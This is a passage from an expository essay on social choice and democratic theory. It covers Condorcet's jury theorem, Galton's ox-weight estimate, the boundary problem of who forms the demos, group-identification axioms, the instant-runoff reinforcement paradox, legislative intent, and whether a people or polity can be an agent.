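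An individualist can answer that prices, techniques and property rights all come from what people did earlier. That is surely true, but those people were also responding to prices and laws. Tracing the history further back never leads to individuals without a social setting.

Elections also have social variables, which do not belong to any individual voter. A supporter of a small party may vote for a larger one because of the polls, the voting rule and the list of candidates. The aggregation rules in Arrow's impossibility theorem are social variables too.

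### Condorcet's jury theorem

Some properties of groups look mysterious until one derives them from individuals. In the same book of 1785 in which he described majority cycles, Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Suppose there is an odd number of voters, *n*, and each has the same probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

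*P*ₙ = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time.

| Voters, each right 60% of the time | Chance that the majority is right |
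|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

The chance rises because adding two voters to a group with an odd number corrects a wrong majority more often than it overturns a right one. The new voters can change the result only if the majority was ahead by a single vote and both of them vote against it. They are *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one, which is 1.5 times when *p* is 0.6.

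The chance that the majority is right also approaches certainty as the number of voters, *n*, grows. The share of voters who are right averages 60%, with a standard deviation (its typical distance from that average) of √(0.24/*n*). For 101 voters this is about 4.9 percentage points, so a wrong majority requires a share about two standard deviations below the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, the chance of a wrong majority is at most 24/*n*. For 10,001 voters that is less than a quarter of one per cent, and the true figure is far smaller.

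This result depends on each voter being right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, then by the same calculation a majority of 101 voters is wrong about 98% of the time. Voters must also report what they believe, and there must be a correct answer to find. This last requirement is why the theorem appeals to readers who take Rousseau's general will to be a fact about the common good that citizens try to discover.

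Voters can lose their independence without becoming less competent. Suppose 51 of the 101 voters copy a newspaper that is right 60% of the time. They form a majority on their own, so the group is right exactly when the newspaper is. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right no more often than that.

Shared evidence can have a similar effect without any copying. Suppose that on four questions out of five the evidence is good, and each voter has a 70% chance of being right. On the fifth it is misleading, and each has only a 20% chance. Overall, each voter is right 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a majority of 101 voters will almost always be right on the first four questions and almost always wrong on the fifth, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding voters will not help, because they see the same misleading evidence.

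The 98% accuracy belongs to the group and to none of its members, like the committee's support for a park, a library and a pool, but we can derive it from facts about the members and the voting rule. Knowing how competent each member is is not enough to derive it, because the voters in the group with the newspaper are equally competent and that group is right only 60% of the time. We also need to know that the voters' errors are independent, which is a relation between voters that we could not find by examining them one at a time.

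### Galton's ox

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported a case with many possible answers instead of two. About 800 visitors to an agricultural fair in rural England had submitted guesses of an ox's weight. As Dietrich and List recount, the ox weighed 1,198 pounds and the median guess was 1,207, an error of 0.75%. Individual guesses were off by far more on average.

The median is connected to majority voting because, with an odd number of guesses, it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. It also limits the influence of wild guesses. If one of the 800 visitors had written down a million pounds, the average would have risen by about 1,250 pounds, more than doubling, but the median would hardly have moved.

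As with the economic panel, the median of a large crowd is likely to be accurate if people's mistakes are independent and are not mostly in one direction. Galton's visitors knew farm animals, which probably helped. But one case cannot show that crowds generally meet these conditions. If a thick coat had made the ox look heavier to everyone, the median would probably have been too high however many people had guessed.

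The visitors didn't have to agree on a weight or act on one. Galton produced the collective estimate by putting their guesses in order and taking the median. The life story of a butcher who guessed 1,150 pounds might explain that guess, but 800 such stories would not explain why the median was so close to the true weight until someone compared the guesses and saw how they were spread around it. Another 800 visitors whose guesses had a similar spread would have produced a median about as accurate.

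## Who belongs to the electorate, and what happens when it is divided

When voters want different things, the result can depend on who votes, whereas replacing Galton's visitors with others would have changed little. Suppose a village with 1,000 voters lies across the river from the town that chose a bridge over its ferry by 5,200 votes to 4,800, and 800 of the villagers prefer the ferry. If the villagers had voted too, the ferry would have won by 5,600 to 5,400. Majority rule produces a result for either set of voters, but it doesn't determine which set to use.

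### Voting on who may vote

Before the town could vote on whether to include the villagers, someone would have to decide whether the villagers may take part in that vote. A further vote to settle this would raise the same question. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, quote Frederick Whelan's 1983 conclusion that democracy cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group itself".

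Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson reject the premise behind the regress, that a decision is democratic only if a democratic decision also fixed who could take part in it. Suppose a king, just before he abdicates, gives all his subjects equal votes and a fair chance to argue their case, and they then decide something unanimously. Their decision seems democratic, even if they would have voted down the king's rules. Similarly, a king's decree is monarchical even if the people once voted to have a king.

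This stops the regress but leaves open whom the king should include. Some choices must be unacceptable. The political scientist Robert Dahl pointed out that otherwise a Soviet Politburo whose members voted among themselves would count as a democracy, with the Politburo as its people.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think that whatever makes democracy valuable also determines who should take part. If it is valuable because people should be able to influence what affects them, the villagers have a claim to vote on the bridge. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that democracy matters because it helps people relate to one another as equals. On that view, the villagers' claim depends on how much they have to do with the town. If democracy is only a means of replacing one governing elite with another, many different electorates would do. Anyone who knows why democracy matters can therefore solve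 the problem. But people who disagree about why it matters may also disagree about the electorate, and they can't settle that disagreement by a vote.

### Being affected and sharing an identity

List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, distinguish two main criteria of membership. The first includes everyone a decision may affect in the demos for that decision. The second defines the demos as people who share a culture and identity.

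Including everyone affected by a decision in the electorate often gives a say to people who should have none. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* extends this objection to groups. If everyone affected by Harvard's admissions had a vote on them, the 35,315 applicants it rejected in 2016 could have outvoted its students and staff. The Navajo Nation's choice between English and Navajo for its elementary schools may affect the jobs of English teachers and the profits of textbook sellers elsewhere, but Stilz thinks the Nation alone should make it.

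Supporters of the criterion can make exceptions for decisions that a person or group has a right to make alone. Stilz replies that an account of these rights would then mostly determine the electorate. Outsiders' interests still limit what insiders may decide. Harvard may not reject applicants because of their race, for example, but this doesn't give applicants a vote.

Who is affected also depends on the options. If the town considers a tunnel as well as a bridge, the farmers whose land the tunnel would cross are affected too. Someone must choose the options before anyone can identify the people affected, and that choice also affects people.

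The philosopher Will Kymlicka defends the criterion of shared identity. He argues that people form a community only if they care about one another's fate and want to share it, and that exposure to the same forces is not enough. He also thinks that citizens deliberate best in political units with a common language or nationality. Robert Goodin objects that our feelings of attachment are morally arbitrary, and that a shared history matters only because it ties people's interests together. The objection seems right where identity would exclude people who live under the same laws. If shared identity were the criterion, a town whose older families don't identify with recent immigrants would have a reason to deny those immigrants a vote on taxes they pay.

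The two criteria can give very different results. Greenhouse gases affect nearly everyone, but few people identify with all of humanity. Encouraging wider sympathies or limiting the effects of each country's decisions on others could narrow the gap, though List and Koenig-Archibugi doubt that either will always work. They also think a demos needs more than a membership criterion, because its members must be able to organise democratically and act together much as a state does.

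### Does a people exist before it votes?

A collectivist might conclude from the boundary problem that a people must exist before anyone can vote. One of Stilz's examples seems to support this. Suppose the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany after 1945, and a referendum of Germans and Americans, all with equal votes, had approved the annexation because almost all the Americans were in favour. Stilz thinks the vote would not have made the annexation legitimate. A collectivist could say this is because the Germans were already a people and the combined electorate was not.

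But Stilz doubts that language or culture marks out peoples before politics begins. On her account, individuals become a people by cooperating through common institutions and coming to value that cooperation. They share connected intentions to work together and to accept certain ways of doing so. The Germans could therefore be a people before the referendum without being anything more than individual Germans and their relations. A normative individualist can also object to the annexation on behalf of each German, since citizens of another country, by outvoting her, would force her to live under institutions she rejects.

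So something other than the vote itself must set the standard for who belongs to the electorate. That standard may refer to rights, to effects on people or to a history of cooperation, none of which requires a collective that exists before its members. Individual consent is not enough either. Stilz denies that a lone dissenter may leave the state and keep his land, because people who live close together need common laws on property and contracts.

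### Letting everyone say who belongs

Some groups have to decide who belongs to them. Israel's Law of Return, for example, requires deciding who is a Jew. Kasher and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, treat such questions as problems of aggregation. Each of *n* people names the set of people, possibly including herself, who she thinks belong to group J. Person *i* names the set *Jᵢ*, and a rule assigns a single set of members to each profile (*J*₁, …, *Jₙ*).

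Kasher and Rubinstein consider five conditions.

- Consensus: someone belongs if everyone says she does, and does not belong if everyone says she doesn't.
- Symmetry: two people have the same status if their views of others match, others' views of them match, and so do their views of themselves and of each other.
- Monotonicity: a member does not lose her place because another person starts saying that she belongs, and a non-member does not gain one because another person stops.
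- Independence: a person's status depends only on opinions about her and on which other people belong.
- The liberal principle: if anyone says that she herself belongs, the group is not empty, and if anyone says that she herself does not, the group does not include everyone.

The only rule that meets all five conditions lets each person decide for herself whether she belongs. To see why, suppose a rule excludes Dora although she says that she belongs. By monotonicity, it also excludes her if nobody else says so. Let M be the set of people it includes in that case. Now suppose instead that Dora and the people in M each name only themselves, and that everyone else names nobody. By consensus, everyone else is out. By symmetry, Dora and the people in M are all in or all out, and by the liberal principle they can't all be out. So Dora is in. But in both cases Dora is the only person who says that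 she belongs, and the other members are the people in M. By independence, her status should be the same in both, which contradicts her being out in the first and in in the second. A similar argument covers people who say that they do not belong.

Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, showed that symmetry, independence and the liberal principle are enough, because together they imply the other two axioms. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems*, replaced the liberal principle with other conditions on whose opinions count. Some of these lead to different rules, and one leads to an impossibility.

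The liberal principle is doubtful for a demos. Combined with symmetry and independence, it lets anyone join by saying that she belongs. That may suit a group whose members have no power over one another, but members of a demos do have such power. Under this rule, the 1,000 villagers could enrol themselves and stop the town's bridge. Kasher and Rubinstein concede that fairness seems to require self-determination for some political groups, but not for professional ones.

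Symmetry is also doubtful. It requires the rule to treat two people alike whenever the opinions about them match, even if one has lived in the town for forty years and the other has never been there. Residence, rights and being affected by a decision can therefore matter only if they change people's opinions.

An earlier procedure by Kasher violates only the liberal principle. It starts with the people everyone recognises as members, adds anyone at least one of them recognises, and repeats this until no one is left to add. This is a little like citizens admitting new ones. But a single member can let in anybody, and if nobody is recognised by everyone at the start, the group stays empty.

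Kasher and Rubinstein's model doesn't solve the boundary problem, because someone must already have decided which *n* people to ask. They call their analysis "a purely logical exercise" and note that Arrow's theorem does not support dictatorship either.

### Between self-definition and majority rule

Majority voting on membership can contradict a unanimous belief. Suppose three people all agree that some of them belong and some do not. Person 1 names herself and Person 2, Person 2 names Persons 1 and 3, and Person 3 names herself and Person 2. Each receives two votes, so all three belong, contrary to what everyone believes. The same pattern of votes approved the park, the library and the pool. If the result must respect a unanimous belief that the group is neither empty nor all-inclusive, only a dictatorship satisfies both consensus and a stronger form of independence, under which a person's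 status depends only on opinions about her.

In *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, Samet and Schmeidler (1998) describe a family of compromises that do not require the result to respect such a belief. In a society of 101 people, the threshold might be ten. A person's own answer about whether she belongs then stands if at least nine others agree with it, and is reversed otherwise. With a threshold of one, everyone decides for herself, and with a threshold of 51, the majority decides.

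Samet and Schmeidler also ask how a group could define itself without interference from outsiders. They require that the result stay the same if non-members change their minds about members. A threshold of ten can violate this, because a member with exactly nine supporters besides herself loses her place if one of them is a non-member who changes his mind. Only self-definition by each individual satisfies this requirement together with monotonicity, the stronger form of independence, and the condition that asking who is in and asking who is out give the same answer. The group's right to define itself thus becomes an individual right, which for a demos brings back the problem of outsiders who enrol themselves.

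*Group identification* derives self-definition from a different argument. If a demos consists of adult residents, its membership list should arguably be the same whether people judge who is an adult resident or judge separately who is an adult and who is a resident. Majority voting fails this test for the same reason that it failed in the contract court. The only rules that pass the test both for groups defined by "and" and for groups defined by "or" are those under which a single opinion settles each person's status. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, that opinion has to be the person's own.

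Deciding how to divide people into several groups is no easier. Suppose delegates from three villages, East, Middle and West, must decide which villages will share a council. East's delegate wants one council for all three villages, Middle's wants East and Middle together, and West's wants Middle and West together. A majority wants East with Middle, and a majority wants Middle with West, but a majority also wants East and West apart. No division satisfies all three majorities. Kasher and Rubinstein report that if a rule respects unanimity and settles each pair only by opinions about that pair, it must be an oligarchy, in which two villages are put together only if every member of a fixed group of delegates agrees. If all the delegates are to have an equal say, that group must include all of them, so each delegate can keep any two villages apart.

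### When both halves choose the same winner

Once an electorate is divided, we can compare what the parts choose with what the whole chooses. Suppose two districts elect a mayor by instant-runoff voting. Voters rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, and each of her ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it. This repeats until someone has a majority.

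| Ranking | District 1 | District 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 8 | 12 |

In District 1, C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A beats B by 9 to 8. In District 2, B has the fewest and drops out, and A beats C by 9 to 8. But if the districts vote together, A has the fewest and drops out, and B beats C by 22 to 12. A is nevertheless the Condorcet winner of the combined electorate, since 22 of the 34 voters prefer A to B and 22 prefer A to C.

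The reinforcement axiom says that if two separate electorates choose the same candidate, their union must choose her too. If there are ties and the two electorates share at least one winner, the union's winners must be exactly the candidates who win in both.

Peyton Young proved in 1975 that only scoring rules satisfy reinforcement, anonymity, neutrality and continuity. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and elects the candidate with the most points. The Borda count is a scoring rule, and so is plurality voting, which gives one point for first place and none for the others. Anonymity and neutrality require the rule to treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) defines continuity as the requirement that, if we add enough copies of one electorate to another, every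 winner in the combined electorate also wins in the copied one.

Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because a candidate who has the most points in both districts also has the most when we add them up. Here is roughly why no other rule works. By anonymity, we can describe an electorate with three candidates by six numbers, which count the voters with each possible ranking. By reinforcement, if A wins in two electorates, she also wins when we add their numbers. The electorates in which A wins therefore form a region without dents, and flat boundaries separate it from the regions where B or C wins. A flat boundary corresponds to a comparison of weighted sums of ballots, and we make the same kind of comparison when we compare points. Neutrality makes the points depend only on a candidate's place in each ranking, and continuity prevents the rule from breaking ties with a second set of points.

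Under a scoring rule, a ballot gives each candidate the same points regardless of who else votes, but under instant-runoff voting, whether a ballot's second choice counts depends on how others have voted. We can still work out who becomes mayor from the 34 rankings, but not from the two districts' choices.

Scoring rules have the same limitation when the districts disagree. If A beats C by 5 to 4 in one district and B beats C by 5 to 4 in the other, C wins the combined plurality vote with eight votes, against five each for A and B, although neither district chose her.

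Reinforcement also conflicts with always electing the Condorcet winner. Suppose six voters are evenly divided among the rankings A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C. Their majority preferences form a cycle, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally must produce a three-way tie. Among five other voters, three rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C, so A is their Condorcet winner. By reinforcement, A should win when all eleven vote together, but B is then the Condorcet winner, beating A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4. Brandt and colleagues prove that with three candidates, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner violates reinforcement once there are at least eight voters, though some such rules satisfy it with up to seven.

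### The paradox in real ballots

McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, looked for the reinforcement paradox in 416 instant-runoff elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association. For elections with more than three candidates, they used the last three remaining. They counted an election as paradoxical if its ballots could be divided into two parts so that a candidate who lost the election would win both. For some American elections, they also checked whether such a division was possible without splitting a precinct, or a district made up of several precincts.

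| Permitted divisions | Elections | With a paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Any, three candidates from the start | 132 | 19 (14.4%) |
| Any, including elections reduced to three | 416 | 103 (24.8%) |
| Along precinct lines | 304 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Along district lines | 84 | 1 (1.2%) |

The paradox cannot occur if a candidate has a majority of first places, because she then also has a majority in at least one of the two parts. Among the elections without such a candidate, 29.7% of those that began with three candidates had a paradox, compared with 37.6% of the whole set.

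These figures are far higher than earlier ones. One previous study simulated two separate electorates of at least 1,000 voters, combined them, and found a paradox about 0.02% of the time. McCune and Wilson think they would have found similarly low rates if they had divided each real election at random. Their higher figures measure how often an election can be divided so that the paradox occurs, not how likely the paradox is when two existing districts merge.

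The paradox affects how officials count votes. A central office can add up each candidate's precinct totals under plurality voting, but it needs the number of ballots with each ranking under instant-runoff voting.

In the 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the US House of Representatives, Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated first, like A in the two-district example. McCune and Wilson found hundreds of ways to divide Alaska's state House districts into two groups that would each have elected him, but none that split the state neatly into north and south. A school board election in Oakland the same year did divide neatly. The two northernmost precincts would have elected Nick Resnick, and so would the other fourteen together, but he lost the election.

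The strength of either candidate's complaint depends on whether the parts had any claim to decide separately. An arbitrary half of the ballots has no such claim. Neighbours in Oakland's northern precincts may at least share interests, but the whole district was choosing one representative. A candidate who says that both halves chose him still has to explain why those halves should count as electorates.

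## Whether an assembly, an electorate or a people can be an agent

Agreement on who belongs to a group doesn't settle whether the group itself is an agent. List and Koenig-Archibugi note that if an agent is anything that has attitudes and acts on them, then people, cats and dogs qualify, as do thermostats on a loose reading, but rocks and armchairs don't. Whether a group qualifies depends on how it is organised. A legislature is a more promising candidate than an electorate because it has standing rules, committees and records.

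### Congress as a "they"

When the wording of a law is unclear, judges often ask what the legislature intended. In "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It': Legislative Intent as Oxymoron" (1992), the American political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that no such intention exists. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and Shepsle saw no way to combine their intentions into one. He also drew on the theory of majority cycles, in which the outcome can depend on who set the order of the votes.

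Suppose the council with one vacant lot orders a garage because its chair arranged the votes so that the garage would win. A judge who must later decide whether the order covers a bicycle shelter can't appeal to what the council wanted most, because there was no option it wanted most.

Textualists, who think judges should ask how a reasonable person would read the law, have such doubts. Manning (2015) argues that these doubts also underlie most rival theories, including legal realism, pragmatism and Dworkin's theory of law.

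The argument from cycles is the weaker part of Shepsle's case. *Lost in Translation*, a reply to scholars who use social choice theory against legislative intent, argues that others claim more in Arrow's name than he proved. Arrow's theorem concerns all possible preference profiles, so it doesn't imply that legislators' preferences about a particular bill form a cycle. Some of the sceptics' conclusions also assume that legislators are omniscient and have infinite resources for changing the law. And people can intend something without having ranked all the alternatives. Someone who can't choose between three flats and tosses a coin still intends to rent the one she takes, and she can say whether she meant to rent the parking space too.

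Conflicting understandings of a bill are a more serious problem. Soames's *Plural Agents, Private Intentions, and Legal Interpretation* (2023) discusses a tax bill that passes with the support of two equal groups of legislators. One group has heard from a supposedly authoritative source that "fruit" has its biological sense, so it believes the bill taxes imported tomatoes. The other has heard that the word has its culinary sense, so it believes the bill exempts them. Tan's *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* defends the view that legislative intent can be an aggregate of what individual legislators intend. If such an aggregate requires a majority, the legislature has no intention about whether to tax imported tomatoes.

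The legal philosopher Richard Ekins looks for the intention in the bill instead. In a passage quoted in Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?*, he concludes that "legislative intent is what is proposed for legislative action". All the members, including those who vote against a bill, intend the result of the vote to be binding, so if it passes they have enacted that proposal together. Their private hopes for it don't matter. If nothing in the proposal settles what "fruit" means, this account still doesn't settle whether the legislature intended to tax tomatoes. But the legislature did intend to tax apples, which are fruit in both senses. An individual's intention can have the same gap, as when someone writes "fruit" on a shopping list without thinking about tomatoes.

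Ekins also expects legislators to help keep the legislature's decisions rational, if necessary by changing their votes. The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* calls this "not bloody likely". *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* raises the related concern that several hundred legislators are unlikely to meet the conditions set by theories of collective intention designed for small groups.

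*Legislative Intent and Agency*, by Collins and Tan, probably gives the best reply to Shepsle, because it doesn't require a legislature's members to share an intention. They think a legislature is an agent with its own "rational point of view", shaped by its procedures and structures. Suppose a parliament may pass a spending bill only if it fits the budget approved earlier in the year. The parliament can then follow a coherent financial policy that no member would have chosen. Shepsle is right that Congress consists of many people with many reasons, but so does a company, and that alone doesn't prevent either from being an agent.

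Moen would answer that the members' strategies explain the policy better than any point of view attributed to the parliament. Legislatures also pass laws that conflict with earlier ones, and often a court notices the conflict. Pettit, in *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Democracy*, describes how courts may strike down or reinterpret such laws so that the polity "speaks in a single legal voice". If the courts make most of these corrections, the legislature and the courts together have a better claim to a consistent point of view than the legislature alone.

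A judge may have to apply a law long after those who voted for it have left office, so *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation* attributes the intention behind it to the legislature as a lasting entity. Later members have left the law in place despite many chances to change or abolish it, so they plausibly still pursue roughly the same aim. This inference is weak where repeal needs the agreement of two chambers and a president, because a law can then survive even if most current legislators oppose it.

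### Hobbes's crowd and Rousseau's assembly

In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes distinguished a people, which has one will and can act, from a crowd, whose members each have their own will and judgement, so that no single action belongs to it. A people exists only where the decision of some person or assembly counts as everyone's. In a democracy, the assembly decides by majority and is the people, while the citizens, taken one by one, are still a crowd. In a monarchy, the subjects are the crowd and, paradoxically, "the King is the people". On this view, subjects who rise against their king can never claim that the people has risen.

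Rousseau accepted that a people needs a single will but denied that a king could supply it. In *The Social Contract* (1762), individuals become a people by uniting in a collective body, and this body makes its own laws in an assembly of all the citizens. Pettit notes that Hobbes, by contrast, would have let the assembly leave government to others and supervise them from a distance.

Both philosophers thought that majority voting would give the assembly a will. Pettit replies that majority voting can leave the assembly with contradictory judgements, like the contract court's, and has no step for correcting them. An assembly could still be an agent if it treated its first votes as straw votes, open to revision. Rousseau's people could therefore be a corporate agent, but it would need more procedure than he described.

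In 2008 Pettit argued that a people has a will only if it is incorporated, meaning organised so that it can form aims and judgements and act on them, and that modern electorates are not incorporated. His 2021 article distinguishes three meanings of "the people". It can mean the population of a territory, which he compares to the set of pet animals in a country. It can mean the citizens, who sometimes act together, like bathers who form a human chain to save a swimmer. Or it can mean a corporate agent, like a club with procedures for choosing its aims and who will carry them out.

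An electorate on polling day resembles a group of bathers carrying out a rescue. The bathers share an aim while the rescue lasts, but have no way of deciding as a group what to do next. Likewise, voters can choose a government together, but if their choice conflicts with last year's referendum, the electorate has no procedure of its own for noticing the conflict and reconsidering. Individual voters, a newspaper or a minister may notice it.

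Pettit considers whether voters could become a corporate agent by electing someone to act for them. He discusses "neo-populists", his term for those who would give elected leaders nearly unlimited power in the people's name. Their system may well avoid inconsistency, because voters in an election don't have to judge several connected propositions. But an ethnic or religious minority that always loses would have no influence on what the state does. Pettit finds it "utterly implausible" to identify such a state with the people.

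He now thinks a constitutional democracy can do better, and again uses the example of a club. If a few permanent members control everything, the membership did not make the club's decisions. But if all members can vote, stand for the committee, challenge what it does and ask for a review of the rules, then "the club" and "the membership" name the same agent. By the same reasoning, if citizens share power over the state more or less equally, the state is the people, organised in a certain way. One can still deny that the electorate has a will, since the agent includes courts, ministers and officials as well as voters.

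Equal power is not enough, however. The inhabitants of a colony under an all-powerful governor have equal power, because none of them has any, but the colonial government is plainly not their corporate body. Citizens must also have enough power for the state's decisions to count as theirs.

### A group that could be organised

List and Koenig-Archibugi set a lower standard for a demos. They distinguish its membership, which they regard as largely a moral question, from its performance, which is largely a matter for social science. People who satisfy the right criterion of membership may still be too divided to govern themselves, as List and Koenig-Archibugi think Iraq's population initially was after the American invasion of 2003. They therefore define a demos as a collection of people with the appropriate membership that is "capable of being organized, in a democratic manner", to function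 as a state-like agent.

List and Koenig-Archibugi don't claim that the demos itself is an agent, and call it "preposterous" to suggest that it should be a full one. It is at most an ingredient of a state, which consists of a demos and suitable institutions. A population has the required capacity if it could, from its present circumstances, come to have democratic institutions and function as an agent through them. The populations of established democracies already function this way. List and Koenig-Archibugi think the population of the European Union has come closer to having this capacity, while Yugoslavia's lost it as the country broke up.

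In practice, they say, a demos needs coherent collective attitudes and enough cohesion to carry out its decisions. An example about climate policy, in which three equal groups make up the world's population, shows why it needs both.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | all countries cut emissions | only rich countries cut | no country cuts |
| Group 2 | only rich countries cut | no country cuts | all countries cut emissions |
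| Group 3 | no country cuts | all countries cut emissions | only rich countries cut |

Majority preferences form a cycle, so it makes no sense to ask which policy the world prefers. If Group 2 grows to 52% of the population and the others shrink to 24% each, majority preferences become the same as Group 2's and are coherent, but people are almost as divided as before. One index of division takes the share of people who favour each option, squares these shares, adds them and divides one by the total. It equals 1 if everyone has the same favourite. Here it falls only from 3 to about 2.6.

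The members can disagree about what to do. List and Koenig-Archibugi think it is more important that they agree on what the issue is about, as the residents with single-peaked preferences did when they argued over how much to spend on a playground. People who see a question in the same terms can often find a compromise that most of them will help carry out. Some agreement on fundamental matters, such as basic rights, may also be necessary.

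Requiring coherent majority preferences seems too strict if it is meant as a condition of the capacity to be an agent. A state can adopt a procedure that produces coherent decisions even when majority preferences form a cycle. List and Koenig-Archibugi allow for this, because they accept criteria other than majority rule and compare their measures to a simple, fallible test for a complicated medical condition.

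A capacity is enough to show that democratic government is possible for a population, which is List and Koenig-Archibugi's main concern, but it does not identify a single demos. The town that voted on a bridge could govern itself, and so, presumably, could the town together with the village across the river. The criterion of membership must determine which of these is the demos.

A group's capacity to become an agent does not justify attributing decisions to it. Just as a hundred strangers who could form a choir have not yet sung anything together, a population that could become part of a democratic state but has no institutions has not yet decided anything. An outsider who claims to speak for it therefore can't be reporting its decision.

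Leijssenaar (2017), in *The Demos as a Plural Subject*, objects that the two parts of the definition can conflict. If everyone affected by a decision ought to have a say, it seems wrong to exclude some of them because the group is too divided to act together. At most, the need to act together is a reason to overcome the division. The objection is especially strong when one side causes the division. If a majority refuses to share any institution with a minority, the two may not form a demos, but the minority surely still has a claim to a say. List and Koenig-Archibugi's definition is safer as an account of which populations can govern themselves than of who has a right to take part.

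### Is the polity the state?

In April 2017 the United States dropped its most powerful non-nuclear bomb on a site in Afghanistan. President Trump gave the order, but it is natural to say that the United States did it. Collins and Lawford-Smith, in *We the People*, ask whether ordinary voters were part of the agent that did it. They assume that a state is an agent, and define the polity as a structure made up of voters, legislature, executive and judiciary. The polity includes everyone who may vote and has basic civil liberties, so in some countries it includes long-term foreign residents, and in many it excludes prisoners. Collins and Lawford-Smith disagree about whether the state is this whole structure or only its official parts. One thinks that the polity usually is the state and the other that it usually isn't, and they present both cases.

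The first question is how much control voters have. The members of a reading group decide which books to consider and then choose among them. Voters seldom decide which wars or treaties their government considers, at least between elections, but over decades they can move whole parties to the left or right. Similarly, a person can't simply choose to have a different job this morning, but she still has control over her career. Sceptics reply that small pressure groups cause most of these shifts in parties. Defenders of the electorate's agency answer that voters who stay out of such groups are often content to leave the work to others. This answer is convincing only if joining would have been easy and effective.

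Officials usually choose among the options themselves, but they take into account what voters will accept. Pettit calls this editorial control, because journalists write differently if they know that an editor may step in. The comparison shows that voters have power over the state, but not that they are part of it. A regulator who can fine a newspaper also affects what its journalists write, without being part of the newspaper.

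The second consideration is unity. Most voters may want their country not to be annihilated, but this doesn't make them an agent, just as humanity isn't an agent because most people want the Earth not to be annihilated. A commitment to common procedures would be more substantial. Stilz thinks that citizens of a democratic state share the aim of making just laws together, but some voters have no such aim. Perhaps the electorate can be an agent without it. A person with conflicting desires is still one agent if she settles the conflict when she acts, and an electoral system settles conflicts between voters whether or not they like it. Against this, Collins and Lawford-Smith cite Hobbes's remark that people who disagree about how to use their strength reduce it "by mutual opposition to nothing". Discussion in which people give reasons and listen to them brings opposing views together to some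 extent, which counting votes does not do by itself.

The last consideration is individual influence. A single vote almost never changes what a state does. One could reply that every vote makes a difference to a decision if we describe it in full detail, including who supported it. But a driver also changes the exact composition of the atmosphere, and that doesn't show that she contributes to the harm. Collins and Lawford-Smith's other suggestion is more promising. Suppose two friends discuss where to have lunch and one of them gets her way. The other still had influence if a better argument from him would have changed the outcome. Minorities that lose have the same kind of influence as long as they get a real hearing.

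Both authors conclude that the answer varies from state to state. The case for identifying the polity with the state is stronger if officials have little discretion to ignore voters, and if citizens deliberate together rather than only vote. Both give the example of Switzerland, which holds referendums or elections every three months and leaves much of the power to 26 cantons and about 2,300 communes. Many parties sit in parliament, and some places have permanent citizens' assemblies. A study of the assembly in the canton of Glarus found that one very good speech by a citizen substantially improves the chances of a challenge to the authorities.

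Switzerland also shows why some official discretion may be useful. In 2000 its voters approved agreements with the European Union that included the free movement of people. In 2014 a narrow majority voted for immigration quotas, which those agreements ruled out. Parliament dealt with the conflict in 2016 by passing a law that gave some local job seekers priority but set no quotas. In 2020 voters rejected a proposal to end free movement. If officials had carried out each vote to the letter, they would have committed the state to incompatible policies. The voters could not have resolved the conflict so smoothly without parliament, but they had the last word. This supports the view that in Switzerland the agent includes both the voters and parliament.

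### What citizens author

If the polity is the state, every member is a partial author of what the state does, including those who voted against the government. But a person can author an act without being guilty of it. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard forces a mother to give up one of her two children. She is the author of that act, but nobody should blame her for it. Collins and Lawford-Smith hold that people are culpable only for what they author without an excuse. A citizen who did all she could to stop a war may well have an excuse.

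If the polity is not the state, voters are not culpable as authors of a war the state wages, but they may still have to help pay for the damage as taxpayers. Other philosophers argue that citizens have such duties because they authorise the state or act together to uphold it.

Measures that make officials more accountable and politics more deliberative also give citizens a larger share in whatever the state does wrong, which reformers may not welcome. Collins and Lawford-Smith ask only whether the state includes the whole polity, but they leave room for other versions. The case of ignored minorities suggests that a state might include most of its voters but exclude a group whose views it has never considered.

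### Acting together through shared plans

Some theorists think citizens can govern together without forming an additional agent. They build on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, in which two people paint a house together if each intends that they paint it, each intends that they do so because of both their intentions and through compatible plans, and both know all this. Each intention belongs to an individual painter, though it concerns what both do together. Stilz applied this account to democracy in 2009, and Chapman develops it further in *Shared Agency and the Ethics of Democracy*.

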